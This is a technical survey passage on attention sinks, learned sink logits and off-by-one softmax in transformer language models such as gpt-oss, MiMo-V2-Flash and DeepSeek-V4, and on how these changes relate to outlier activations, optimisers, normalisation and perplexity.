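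According to Hugging Face's *GptOss* documentation, gpt-oss also adds learned bias vectors to the queries, keys, values and attention output. With ordinary softmax, the value bias would add the same vector to a head's output for every query, because the weights always sum to one. With a sink logit, that contribution shrinks as the sink takes a larger share of the weight. The sink doesn't affect the output bias, so a gpt-oss layer can still add a fixed vector when all its heads output nothing, much as idle heads do in LLaMA2-7B.

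### Implementation

The simplest implementation appends the sink logit to the real logits as an extra column, applies ordinary softmax, and drops that column before multiplying the weights by the value vectors. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a sink logit of 1.1, the softmax gives 0.524, 0.193, 0.071 and 0.213. Dropping the last number leaves weights that sum to 0.787. Rescaling these weights to sum to one would cancel the sink's effect and restore ordinary softmax exactly.

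To prevent overflow, the code should include the sink logit when it computes the maximum to subtract, just as code for the off-by-one softmax should include the phantom key's 0. The formula in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes the sink logit in this maximum.

Another implementation mistake is to scale the sink logit. Attention code divides each query-key product by the square root of the head's width (8 in gpt-oss, where the width is 64), but the learned sink logit is already on the final scale. ONNX Runtime's *[CUDA] Support head_sink in flash attention for GQA*, a note on a software change, specifies that the sink value needs no further scaling. Dividing a sink logit of 4.1 by 8 would reduce it to about 0.5. With 1,024 real logits at zero, the phantom mass would then be 0.16% instead of 5.6%.

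The extra-column method is too slow for long texts because it stores every logit, and at 131,072 tokens a single head has about 17 billion query-key pairs. Fast implementations such as Flash Attention instead process the keys in blocks and keep only running totals. PyTorch's standard attention function, scaled dot-product attention, returns the output without exposing the logits. Hugging Face gives this as the reason its gpt-oss code in the Transformers library does not support that function. It recommends Flash Attention or Flex Attention, a PyTorch function that lets programmers modify individual logits.

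Flex Attention cannot add a column either, since it handles one query-key pair at a time, but PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) documentation lists an option to return the log-sum-exp for each query. Hugging Face's code uses that number to correct the ordinary output, in effect multiplying it by one minus the phantom mass. The correction needs only one extra number per query, so a fast implementation can support sink logits without storing the full table. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running trained models, builds the sink into its own Flash Attention code instead.

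Training software must also compute the gradient of the sink logit. SandAI's *FFA with Attention Sink* describes this as non-trivial for Flash Attention-style code, particularly when several processors share the work. If eight processors each handled part of the text and added the sink term to their own totals, the combined denominator would include the term eight times, which is the same as raising *b*<sub>h</sub> by about 2.1. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* documentation nevertheless lists the feature in its training library as "learnable softmax", and Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, provides a version based on Flex Attention.

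Sink logits have no key or value vectors, although some descriptions treat them as tokens. Hugging Face calls them "learnable auxiliary tokens", and Unsloth equates them with the learnable sink token that Xiao and colleagues tested. MIT Han Lab describes the two designs as a trade-off between flexibility and simplicity, and considers OpenAI's version easier to add to an existing architecture.

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) notes that a model that has already learned to use an ordinary sink needs further training when sink logits are added. If the new logits start very low, the model behaves as before, and its heads keep depending on the first token until training changes that.

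### How gpt-oss-20b uses its sink logits

Wang measured the attention of gpt-oss-20b on eight 1,024-token passages from Wikipedia. Because the Hugging Face code drops the sink column after the softmax, Wang calculated the phantom mass as one minus the sum of the remaining weights. The last column of the table compares the average length of the first token's value vector with that of later tokens.

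| Layers | Phantom mass | First token's share of the remaining attention | Relative length of its value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 windowed layers | 48% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| 12 full-attention layers | 34% | 6.4% | 1.31 |

The phantom key created by the sink logit takes almost half of the attention in the windowed layers and about a third in the others. These averages over heads and queries do not show whether most heads discard a moderate share of their attention or some discard nearly all of it while others discard none.

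The learned sink logits are larger in the full-attention layers, which is consistent with how softmax depends on the number of tokens. If the token logits are the same, a head that attends to 1,024 tokens needs a sink logit 2.1 higher than a head that attends to 128 tokens to discard the same share of attention.

The first token gets a low share of attention in windowed layers partly because the window prevents seven-eighths of the queries from attending to it. But if every query spread its attention evenly over the tokens within reach, the first token would still get about 0.5% on average, and the measured share is lower. The windowed layers therefore show no preference for the first token even where they can attend to it.

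Six of the full-attention layers still place 9% to 17% of their attention on the first token, at least 12 times the roughly 0.7% it would get under uniform attention. An ordinary attention sink in a standard model also draws heavy attention, but its value vector is typically short. In these six layers, the first token's value vector is 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as those of later tokens, so Wang concludes that the heads use the first token for its content.

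The lengths alone don't establish this, because a long value vector shows that the first token adds something substantial to the output, but the vector could be nearly the same in every text. The test passages were also plain text, and the first token may behave differently in the chat format gpt-oss normally uses, which marks the start of each message. In Wang's own models, of at most 350 million parameters, the first token's share of attention fell below 1% with a sink logit, so the attention that remains on it in gpt-oss is not an inevitable result of the method.

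Another experiment suggests that gpt-oss can still strengthen or weaken a sink through its residual stream. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) shifted the residual-stream vectors at layer 10, a windowed layer, along a direction chosen beforehand. Average sink strength in the full-attention layers 11, 13 and 15 was higher when the vectors were shifted one way than when they were shifted the other. The difference averaged 0.056 and was positive for all 30 test prompts. The sink logits are fixed after training, so the change must have come from the queries and keys.

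### Adoption and published tests

Su and colleagues list gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as examples of the same method. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the model's sink logits follow the gpt-oss design. MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, relies on windowed attention more than gpt-oss does, with 128-token windows in 39 of its 48 layers. The other nine layers attend to the whole text.

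Xiaomi tested the idea on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. It trained four versions on 250 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and measured their accuracy on standard benchmarks. The table shows the five benchmarks that have reported results for all four versions. MMLU and TriviaQA test knowledge, BBH tests reasoning, and GSM8K and MATH test mathematics.

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH | Mean |
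|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 | 41.8 |
| 128-token windows, no sink logit | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 | 41.2 |
| 128-token windows, sink logit | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 | 43.1 |
| 512-token windows, sink logit | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 | 43.2 |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the sink logit. It raised the mean by 1.9 points, with gains of more than three points on MMLU and BBH and no change on GSM8K. The table has only one run per version, but a gain of this size is unlikely to be noise, because Zhao and colleagues found that random variation between runs of a smaller model changed their 12-task average by only about 0.2 points.

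Without the sink logit, the windowed model was slightly worse than full attention, and with it, the model was better. Xiaomi did not report a full-attention model with sink logits, so the results do not show whether windowed attention is more accurate when both designs have them. They also do not show whether the sink logit matters more for short windows, because there is no 512-token version without one to compare.

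In its later tests, Xiaomi used sink logits in every windowed model, so differences between these models reflect window length. After further training on longer texts, the model with 128-token windows matched or beat full attention on all four long-text benchmarks, while the model with 512-token windows did worse than full attention on three of them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, that can process up to a million tokens. To make this practical, DeepSeek merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry. Some layers select a limited number of these entries for each query, while others compress the text much more heavily and attend to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also attend to a short window of recent, uncompressed tokens. Each head adds the exponential of a learned sink logit to its softmax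 denominator, a technique DeepSeek credits to OpenAI and to Xiao and colleagues. DeepSeek says this lets a head's total attention differ from one, and even come close to zero.

An ordinary sink would be awkward in this design, although DeepSeek does not give this as its reason. Compression mixes the first token with its neighbours, and a layer that selects entries may not pick the one containing it. Each compressed entry also serves as both key and value, and DeepSeek normalises its size just before attention. An ordinary sink combines a key that attracts many queries with an unusually short value vector, which is difficult when the same normalised vector serves as both. DeepSeek has since revised its compressed attention in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

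StepFun chose a gate on each head's output instead of a learned sink for its 196-billion-parameter Step 3.5 Flash, which has three layers with 512-token windows for every full-attention layer. The gate is similar to the one that Bondarenko and colleagues tested in OPT. StepFun compared it with a learned sink whose value doesn't depend on the input, using two 100-billion-parameter models trained on about 250 billion tokens each. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that the gate scored higher on all six benchmarks, with an average of 64.4 against 62.5 for the sink.

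StepFun describes the gate as a sink that depends on the data. Because the gate's score does not come from the attention logits, it can suppress a head's output when a query matches a key strongly, or let the output through when the match is weak. The comparison lacks a baseline with neither mechanism, so it shows that the gate worked better than the learned sink logits but not how much the sink logits contributed.

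The clearest negative result comes from *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which added gpt-oss-style sink logits to a test model with 10 billion parameters. The learned sink absorbed much of the unneeded attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, especially where the learned sink received little attention. Perplexity on text from agent tasks, such as software engineering, did not improve consistently. The researchers left the sink logits out of their final design, citing the added complexity and the remaining first-token sink.

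MiniMax's and Xiaomi's results may differ because the first token stayed available as a sink in MiniMax's model, whereas most layers of Xiaomi's model could no longer attend to it after 128 tokens. In MiniMax's design, each query selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens from anywhere in the preceding text. Lai and colleagues found that the selection mechanism learned to include the first block in all layers and heads, although no rule required it. The two tests also differ in model size, training data and benchmarks, so this explanation remains untested.

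Because MiniMax's design keeps the ordinary sink, nearly every query selects the same early block, and the processor assigned to that block would have far more work than the others. Lai and colleagues had to write a scheduler that splits the work on such blocks among many processors.

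## Do these changes remove outlier activations?

Changes to the softmax usually shrink massive activations, the extreme values at the first token. They have much less effect on outlier dimensions, the coordinates that are large across many tokens, which also depend on the optimiser and the normalisation layers. Many studies report a single measure that mixes the two, so they disagree about whether letting a head output nothing removes outliers. One study found no massive activations in gpt-oss, while another saw signs of them.

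### Off-by-one softmax at the first token and elsewhere

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues at Huawei measured the two kinds of outlier separately. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 models from scratch on web text, with either ordinary or off-by-one softmax. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Some models used Adam, the standard choice, and others used OrthoAdam, a variant the researchers designed.

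Kurtosis was calculated across the coordinates of each token's residual-stream vector, then averaged over layers. The last column shows how often the first token received more of a head's attention than any other token.

| Model | Softmax | Optimiser | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens | First token ranks top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
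| GPT-2, 60M | Ordinary | Adam | 313.8 | 77.9 | 1,856 | 267 | 48.9% |
| GPT-2, 60M | Off-by-one | Adam | 105.6 | 81.4 | 305 | 259 | 2.1% |
| GPT-2, 60M | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 260.8 | 10.6 | 1,420 | 115 | 36.5% |
| GPT-2, 60M | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 7.6 | 7.0 | 93 | 88 | 1.9% |
| GPT-2, 130M | Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 52.7% |
| GPT-2, 130M | Off-by-one | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 968 | 2.4% |
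| GPT-2, 130M | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 433 | 42.4% |
| GPT-2, 130M | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 262 | 1.9% |
| Llama 2, 130M | Ordinary | Adam | 435.0 | 170.0 | 4,623 | 1,627 | 10.5% |
| Llama 2, 130M | Off-by-one | Adam | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1,340 | 1,229 | 1.6% |
| Llama 2, 130M | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 4,686 | 1,629 | 10.3% |
| Llama 2, 130M | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 4.2 | 6.9 | 161 | 157 | 1.7% |

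With Adam, off-by-one softmax nearly eliminated the sink in all three models. It also reduced the largest value at the first token to roughly the level of the other tokens. But the kurtosis of the other tokens did not fall in any of the models.

In the GPT-2 models, OrthoAdam alone had nearly the opposite effect. It cut the kurtosis of ordinary tokens by a factor of seven, while the first token kept most of its extreme values and remained a strong sink. Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are separate phenomena with separate causes. Their results support this for outlier dimensions, but massive activations shrink along with the sink, and they consider a connection plausible for the most extreme values.

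In the Llama 2 model, every figure for OrthoAdam alone is within 2% of the corresponding figure for Adam. Two training runs with different optimisers would normally differ by more than that, so this row may contain an error.

The researchers also trained larger GPT-2 models with either both changes or neither. At 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together cut the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and that of the other tokens from 352 to 3.0. Quantizing weights, inputs and outputs to 8-bit integers, with one scale for each tensor, raised the standard model's perplexity from 13.4 to 45.1, but raised that of the model with both changes only from 13.3 to 13.5. The researchers did not quantize models with only one of the changes, so these results don't show how much off-by-one softmax contributes.

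### How OrthoAdam works

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight in the model, one of its gradient (*m*) and one of its squared gradient (*v*). At each step it changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by each weight's own typical gradient size, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) simply moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

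As a result, Adam's steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. On the first step, Adam moves both by the same amount. If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.1 and −7.0. Adam again takes steps of equal size along both coordinates, but in the original coordinates only the first weight moves. SGD would take the same step in either set of coordinates.

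Adam stores its averages in the same coordinates as the model's weights. Kaul and colleagues suspected that this lets Adam make unusually large updates to the weights that write to particular coordinates of the residual stream. They had noticed that the largest weights in their models act on the coordinates where the outliers appear.

OrthoAdam leaves the model unchanged but computes Adam's updates in rotated coordinates. For each weight tensor, it draws a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates (and possibly reflects) vectors without changing their lengths, and keeps it fixed throughout training. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by *Q*, uses the result to update Adam's running averages and compute its step, then multiplies the step by the transpose of *Q* to return to the original coordinates. Any directions that Adam is biased towards are then unlikely to line up with single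 coordinates of the residual stream.

Spreading a large component over many coordinates lowers kurtosis without shortening the vector. For example, a vector with 1,024 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, has a kurtosis of about 1,020. A rotation that spreads the large component evenly adds about 31 to every coordinate and lowers the kurtosis to 3.

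Activations can be large even when their kurtosis is about 3. In the 350-million-parameter GPT-2 model with both changes, the first token's kurtosis was 3.1, but its largest value averaged 388, compared with 40,196 in the standard model. Its activations are much easier to quantize than activations with a kurtosis in the hundreds, because the other coordinates are large too.

### The type of normalisation matters too

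The models in the table above use a modified normalisation layer. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, divides a vector by its root mean square and then usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Kaul and colleagues replaced these scales with a single scale for the whole vector. They tested this change in 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, using shorter training runs of 40,000 steps.

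| Softmax | Normalisation | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | LayerNorm | Adam | 264 | 1,104 |
| Off-by-one | LayerNorm | Adam | 245 | 649 |
| Off-by-one | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | Adam | 230 | 629 |
| Off-by-one | RMSNorm, single scale | Adam | 140 | 432 |
| Off-by-one | RMSNorm, single scale | RMSProp | 70.5 | 302 |
| Off-by-one | RMSNorm, single scale | SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 |
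| Off-by-one | RMSNorm, single scale | SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| Off-by-one | RMSNorm, single scale | OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary | RMSNorm, single scale | OrthoAdam | 323 | 726 |
| Off-by-one | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | OrthoAdam | 381 | 737 |
| Off-by-one | LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | 188 | 515 |

The SGD results are the strongest evidence that the optimiser matters. RMSProp, which like Adam scales each weight's step by its typical gradient size, gave a kurtosis of 70.5, while SGD gave 5 or less. However, all the SGD models also had off-by-one softmax and a single normalisation scale, and were trained eight times as long as the others, so the test doesn't show that SGD would prevent outliers in an ordinary transformer.

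OrthoAdam also needed both of the other changes to bring the kurtosis close to 3. With off-by-one softmax but a separate scale for each coordinate, it gave a higher kurtosis than Adam (381 against 230). Kaul and colleagues' ablation suggests that the optimiser is one of several causes of outliers, although they call adaptive optimisers such as Adam the primary cause.

Symmetry may explain part of this. RMSNorm with a single scale treats all directions alike, so rotating its input rotates its output. A separate scale for each coordinate breaks this symmetry, and an optimiser that does not favour particular coordinates cannot restore it. Symmetry does not explain why OrthoAdam did worse than Adam with separate scales, or why the first token's extreme values stay in a few coordinates when OrthoAdam is the only change.

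### Experiments in which outliers disappear

In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Zhao and colleagues conclude that softmax is the root cause of outliers. They count a value as an outlier only if its magnitude is more than 1,000 times the average, so their results concern massive activations. They trained GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens with five versions of attention.

| Version of attention | What it adds | Massive activations |
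|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | Yes |
| Fixed bias | The same learned vector at every token | Yes |
| Query-dependent bias | A learned vector whose strength depends on the query; real tokens keep all their attention | Yes |
| Bias inside the softmax | A learned vector whose key competes with real tokens for attention | No |
| Scaling factor | A number, computed from the input, that multiplies the head's output | No |

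For the bias inside the softmax, the head's output is

$$o = \frac{e^{s'} v' + \sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{e^{s'} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad s' = \frac{q \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *k*′ and *v*′ are a learned key and value. Setting both to zero gives the off-by-one softmax.

The query-dependent bias and the bias inside the softmax add the same vector with the same strength. The only difference is that the extra key takes attention away from real tokens when the bias is inside the softmax. Massive activations disappeared only in that case, which suggests that the model uses them to turn down a head's output, as the no-op hypothesis predicts.

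Sun and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 develops no massive activations with a bias of this kind. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a learned key with a value of zero is enough to draw the sink away from real tokens. They also found that no sink forms when a separate sigmoid for each token replaces softmax. These results are compatible with the Huawei experiments, where off-by-one softmax removed most of the first token's excess and did not affect the other tokens.

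Hu and colleagues (2024) derived OutEffHop, an attention layer with off-by-one softmax, from Hopfield networks, a classic model of associative memory. They reported smaller outliers in BERT, OPT and vision transformers. Luo and colleagues later tested OutEffHop in the models with attention residuals described earlier, in which each layer reads a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs.

| Model | Measure | Original model | With attention residuals | With attention residuals and OutEffHop |
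|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Kurtosis | 3.05 | 91.7 | 3.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Maximum infinity norm | 4.7 | 84.4 | 13.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | W8A8 perplexity | 9.5 | 30.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Kurtosis | 3.02 | 93.0 | 3.04 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Maximum infinity norm | 4.6 | 74.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | W8A8 perplexity | 11.2 | 36.6 | 10.6 |

OutEffHop brought kurtosis back to its original level, but the largest values remained about three times as large as in the original models. Most of the outliers came from the conversion to attention residuals, as in the clipped softmax test on these models, so the result provides little evidence about standard transformers.

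A kurtosis of 3 in an ordinary Llama model is also surprising. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu, reports that 99.8% of the tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary trigger massive activations when placed first in the text. Either the 1-billion-parameter model is very different from the 8B model, or the averaging in Luo and colleagues' measure hides such values.

The full method, OASIS, adds phantom keys to both softmaxes and lowers the weight of layers whose heads discard more attention than average. It cut the average attention on the first token from 56% to 1% in the LLaMA model and from 50% to 0.1% in the Qwen model. The phantom keys received 22% of the attention in the LLaMA model but only 0.04% in the Qwen model, so in Qwen they did not simply take over the first token's share.

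### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

If massive activations existed only to create sinks, the two should always appear together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio measures how common first-token sinks are across heads.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
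|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention or feed-forward block | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the token's current vector | 6.4% | 186 |
| One such gate per token, shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
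| Gate for each head, the same for every token | 41.3% | 1,884 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. The model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the standard model, though its largest activation was only 153. Training only on later positions produced far fewer sinks but activations ten times as large.

Massive activations are therefore not necessary for a sink, and they can grow even when sinks are rare. In ordinary models, a large value followed by normalisation seems to be a convenient way to mark the sink token. When a change to the architecture makes this difficult, the model learns to mark the token in a different way.

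The results with gates support the idea that heads use sinks to reduce their output. A gate computed from the current token removed most sinks and massive activations, while a gate with the same value for every token removed few sinks. The amount of reduction needs to vary with the text, and a constant gate scales the output equally for every token.

Other gating experiments had similar results. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a gate on the attention output of Pythia-410M reduced both the sink and the largest coordinate, which fell from 643 to 157 in the layer where it was highest. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reviews the larger gating study described earlier. The gate that removed most of the attention on the first token also lowered the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94.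 A gate shared by all heads also reduced activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.

In Rizwan and colleagues' own models, sink strength and activation size changed independently, and gating did not have its usual effect on sinks. But these models had only about one million parameters, far fewer than any of the other models.

Some researchers argue that massive activations cause sinks, because the activations begin in earlier layers of a trained model than the sinks do. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that this order is consistent. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues switched off the feed-forward layers that create massive activations in several models. This generally weakened the sinks, although some models kept them.

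These tests show how a trained model produces its sinks, but not why training created the large values. Early layers may learn to produce them because heads in later layers need a sink. In the GPT-2 experiments with modified attention, which address this question more directly, the massive activations disappeared when heads had another way to reduce their output.

### Why outlier dimensions survive

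Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that outlier dimensions do for normalisation layers what sinks do for softmax. RMSNorm turns coordinate *i* of a vector *x* into

$$\lambda_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

where *d* is the number of coordinates and λ<sub>i</sub> the learned scale for coordinate *i*. As in the four-step hypothesis, one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. If its own scale is close to zero, it then contributes almost nothing itself.

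For example, in a vector with 1,000 coordinates of magnitude 1 and one outlier of 30, normalisation shrinks the other coordinates to 0.73. If the outlier is 60, they shrink to 0.47. If the outlier coordinate is then multiplied by a scale of 0.004, the outlier of 60 ends up at 0.11. The model can thus use a single coordinate to control the magnitude of all the others.

An attention sink does the same in softmax. Its large logit corresponds to the outlier, and its small-norm value vector corresponds to the near-zero scale. A phantom key takes over this role in attention but not in RMSNorm, which would explain why off-by-one softmax leaves outlier dimensions in place.

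The learned scales support this account. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 304 was an outlier at nearly every token. Its scale fell as low as 0.004, while most other scales stayed close to 1.

They also trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and recorded the largest activation.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
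| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gate on attention output | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gate on attention output, learned scales before normalisation | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gates on attention output and after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |
| Linear attention, without softmax | 510 | 1.933 |
| Standard attention, DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 73 | 2.216 |

The learned scales applied before normalisation are the counterpart of a sink logit. They can enlarge a coordinate inside the normalisation step, so the residual stream does not need to contain the large value. A gate after normalisation rescales the vector directly, and it reduced outliers further.

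In a model with linear attention, which has no softmax, massive activations disappeared but outlier dimensions persisted. This suggests that softmax alone does not cause both.

When Qiu and colleagues limited outliers directly by capping residual-stream values at 100, training of the standard model diverged. When they added a gate to the attention output, training succeeded even with a cap of 10. This suggests that the model needs some way to rescale its attention output, and that it doesn't need extreme values once it has one.

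The evidence on DynamicTanh conflicts. Using it raised the loss considerably in Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, even after they tuned the learning rate. But the 7-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reached the same perplexity as its standard counterpart. So it is unclear whether a model needs normalisation to rescale its vectors, or whether the higher loss in the smaller model came from some other part of the training recipe.

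The rescaling and optimiser explanations may both be partly right. Normalisation could create a use for a large component, while Adam makes that component likely to settle in one coordinate. OrthoAdam's dependence on a single normalisation scale is consistent with this, because a separate scale for each coordinate makes it easy to suppress an outlier after it has affected the normalisation. A single scale removes that option, though the next weight matrix could learn to suppress the outlier instead.

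### Outliers in gpt-oss

Both kinds of outlier could occur in gpt-oss, whose learned sink logits let heads discard attention but leave normalisation unchanged. Qiu and colleagues compared it with three other open models, averaging activations over all layers. In Qwen3-235B, which has no sink logits, two coordinates at the first token exceeded 1,000. They found no such extreme values in gpt-oss, but it still had outlier dimensions. Off-by-one softmax produced the same pattern in the small GPT-2 models.

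Queipo-de Llano and colleagues reached a different conclusion about massive activations. For both gpt-oss models, they plotted the length of the first token's vector and the share of heads that give that token more than 30% of their attention. Sinks were still present, particularly in the middle layers, and rose and fell as full-attention and windowed layers alternated.

They suggest that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations because its sink logit has no value vector. The model adds a learned bias to its attention output, but this bias is the same for every token, so it could replace only part of what a sink's value vector does.

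The two studies also measured different things. A vector can be long without any extreme coordinate, and averaging over layers lowers a value that is large in only a few of them. The first token in gpt-oss may therefore have an unusually long vector in some middle layers but no coordinates in the thousands. That would fit Wang's finding that some full-attention layers in gpt-oss-20b still attend heavily to the first token.

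Queipo-de Llano and colleagues present their gpt-oss results only as plots, and the plot for the larger model comes from a single maths problem. OpenAI has not released a version of gpt-oss without sink logits, so neither study can show how much difference the sink logits made.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers calculating kurtosis differently. Kaul and colleagues calculate it separately for each token, so it can't exceed the number of coordinates in the token's vector. Bondarenko and colleagues reported a kurtosis of 3,076 for BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, so they must have pooled values from several tokens.

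A single token can greatly change a pooled figure. In an example with 1,024 tokens of 1,000 coordinates each, most values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One coordinate equals 20 at every token except the first, where it equals 1,000. The next table shows what happens if a change to the softmax reduces that 1,000 to 20.

| | Kurtosis, all tokens pooled | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, each other token |
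|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 173,000 | 1,000 | 83 |
| After | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The pooled kurtosis falls by more than 99.9%, even though the outlier dimension is as large as before at all the other tokens. The maximum has the same weakness because it reflects only the most extreme value. Counting every value above 6, as Dettmers and colleagues did, would give nearly the same result before and after the change.

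Different types of model have different outliers. Qiu and colleagues point out that the outliers in BERT mostly resemble massive activations in causal models, because they occur at special tokens such as separators. This helps explain why clipped softmax removed nearly all of them in BERT. The three small models in the Huawei study had both kinds, so removing the sink left much of the outlier problem.

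Training settings can affect outliers as much as the choice of softmax does. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while sinks became less common. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848, even though sinks became more common. Under the four-step hypothesis, outliers should keep growing during training, but Qiu and colleagues also saw them rise early and then decline as the learning rate fell. A test of a new softmax therefore needs a control model with the same normalisation, optimiser settings and length of training.

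## What the changes do to perplexity and task accuracy

Letting heads output nothing has little effect on how well a model predicts text. In the most careful comparison, by Wang, a learned sink logit lowered perplexity by about 1.8% in a very small model. In larger models the reduction was 1% or less, and at the two largest sizes it was hard to distinguish from chance. Mechanisms that scale attention according to each token's content sometimes lower perplexity more, but partly for reasons unrelated to letting heads output nothing. Task accuracy also barely changes, except in Xiaomi's models with mostly windowed attention, where the sink logit clearly helped.

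The original BERT tests of clipped softmax and the Huawei tests of off-by-one softmax with OrthoAdam also found only small differences in perplexity.

### Wang's matched training runs

Wang trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models had 10 to 350 million parameters and were trained on 0.2 to 5.8 billion tokens. Wang trained each version of attention with three random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training text, so two models with the same seed differ only in their attention.

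The loss is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, an improvement of Δ nats changes perplexity by the factor

$$\frac{\text{new perplexity}}{\text{old perplexity}} = e^{-\Delta}$$

At 10 million parameters, off-by-one softmax lowered the loss by 0.0160 nats. The learned sink logit lowered it by 0.0185 nats, reducing perplexity from 67.5 to 66.2, and added only one parameter per head, or 36 in total. The sink logit beat off-by-one softmax with all three seeds, but by only 0.0025 nats on average, so most of the benefit came from having a phantom key at all.

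Adding a learned sink token to the start of every text improved the loss by 0.0025 nats, with a standard error of 0.0041, so the gain is within the noise. Unlike a phantom key, this token has a value vector, so the attention it absorbs still adds to the head's output. Wang included it to test whether the absorbed attention must contribute nothing, and the result suggests that it should, at least in a model this small.

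The larger models did not include off-by-one softmax or the sink token. The table shows the improvement from the sink logit at each size.

| Parameters | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean gain (nats) | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0160 | 0.0144 | 0.0251 | 0.0185 | −1.8% |
| 50M | 0.0070 | 0.0061 | 0.0072 | 0.0068 | −0.7% |
| 124M | 0.0101 | 0.0018 | 0.0036 | 0.0052 | −0.5% |
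| 350M | 0.0013 | 0.0271 | 0.0026 | 0.0103 | −1.0% |

### Telling a small gain from chance

The sink logit improved the loss in all twelve comparisons, which makes it unlikely that it has no effect at all. The size of the effect is much less certain. For three differences with standard deviation *s*, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\text{mean} \pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The factor is as large as 4.30 because three values give only a rough estimate of *s*. The interval is 0.004 to 0.033 nats at 10 million parameters, 0.005 to 0.008 at 50 million, −0.006 to 0.016 at 124 million, and −0.026 to 0.046 at 350 million. Only the two smallest sizes show a clear gain on their own, because their intervals lie entirely above zero.

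Pairing the seeds can reduce this uncertainty, because an order of the training text that lowers both models' losses equally doesn't change the difference between them. At 50 million parameters, pairing cut the standard error from 0.0015 to 0.0003 nats. At the other sizes, pairing hardly helped, because the same seed affected the two models differently.

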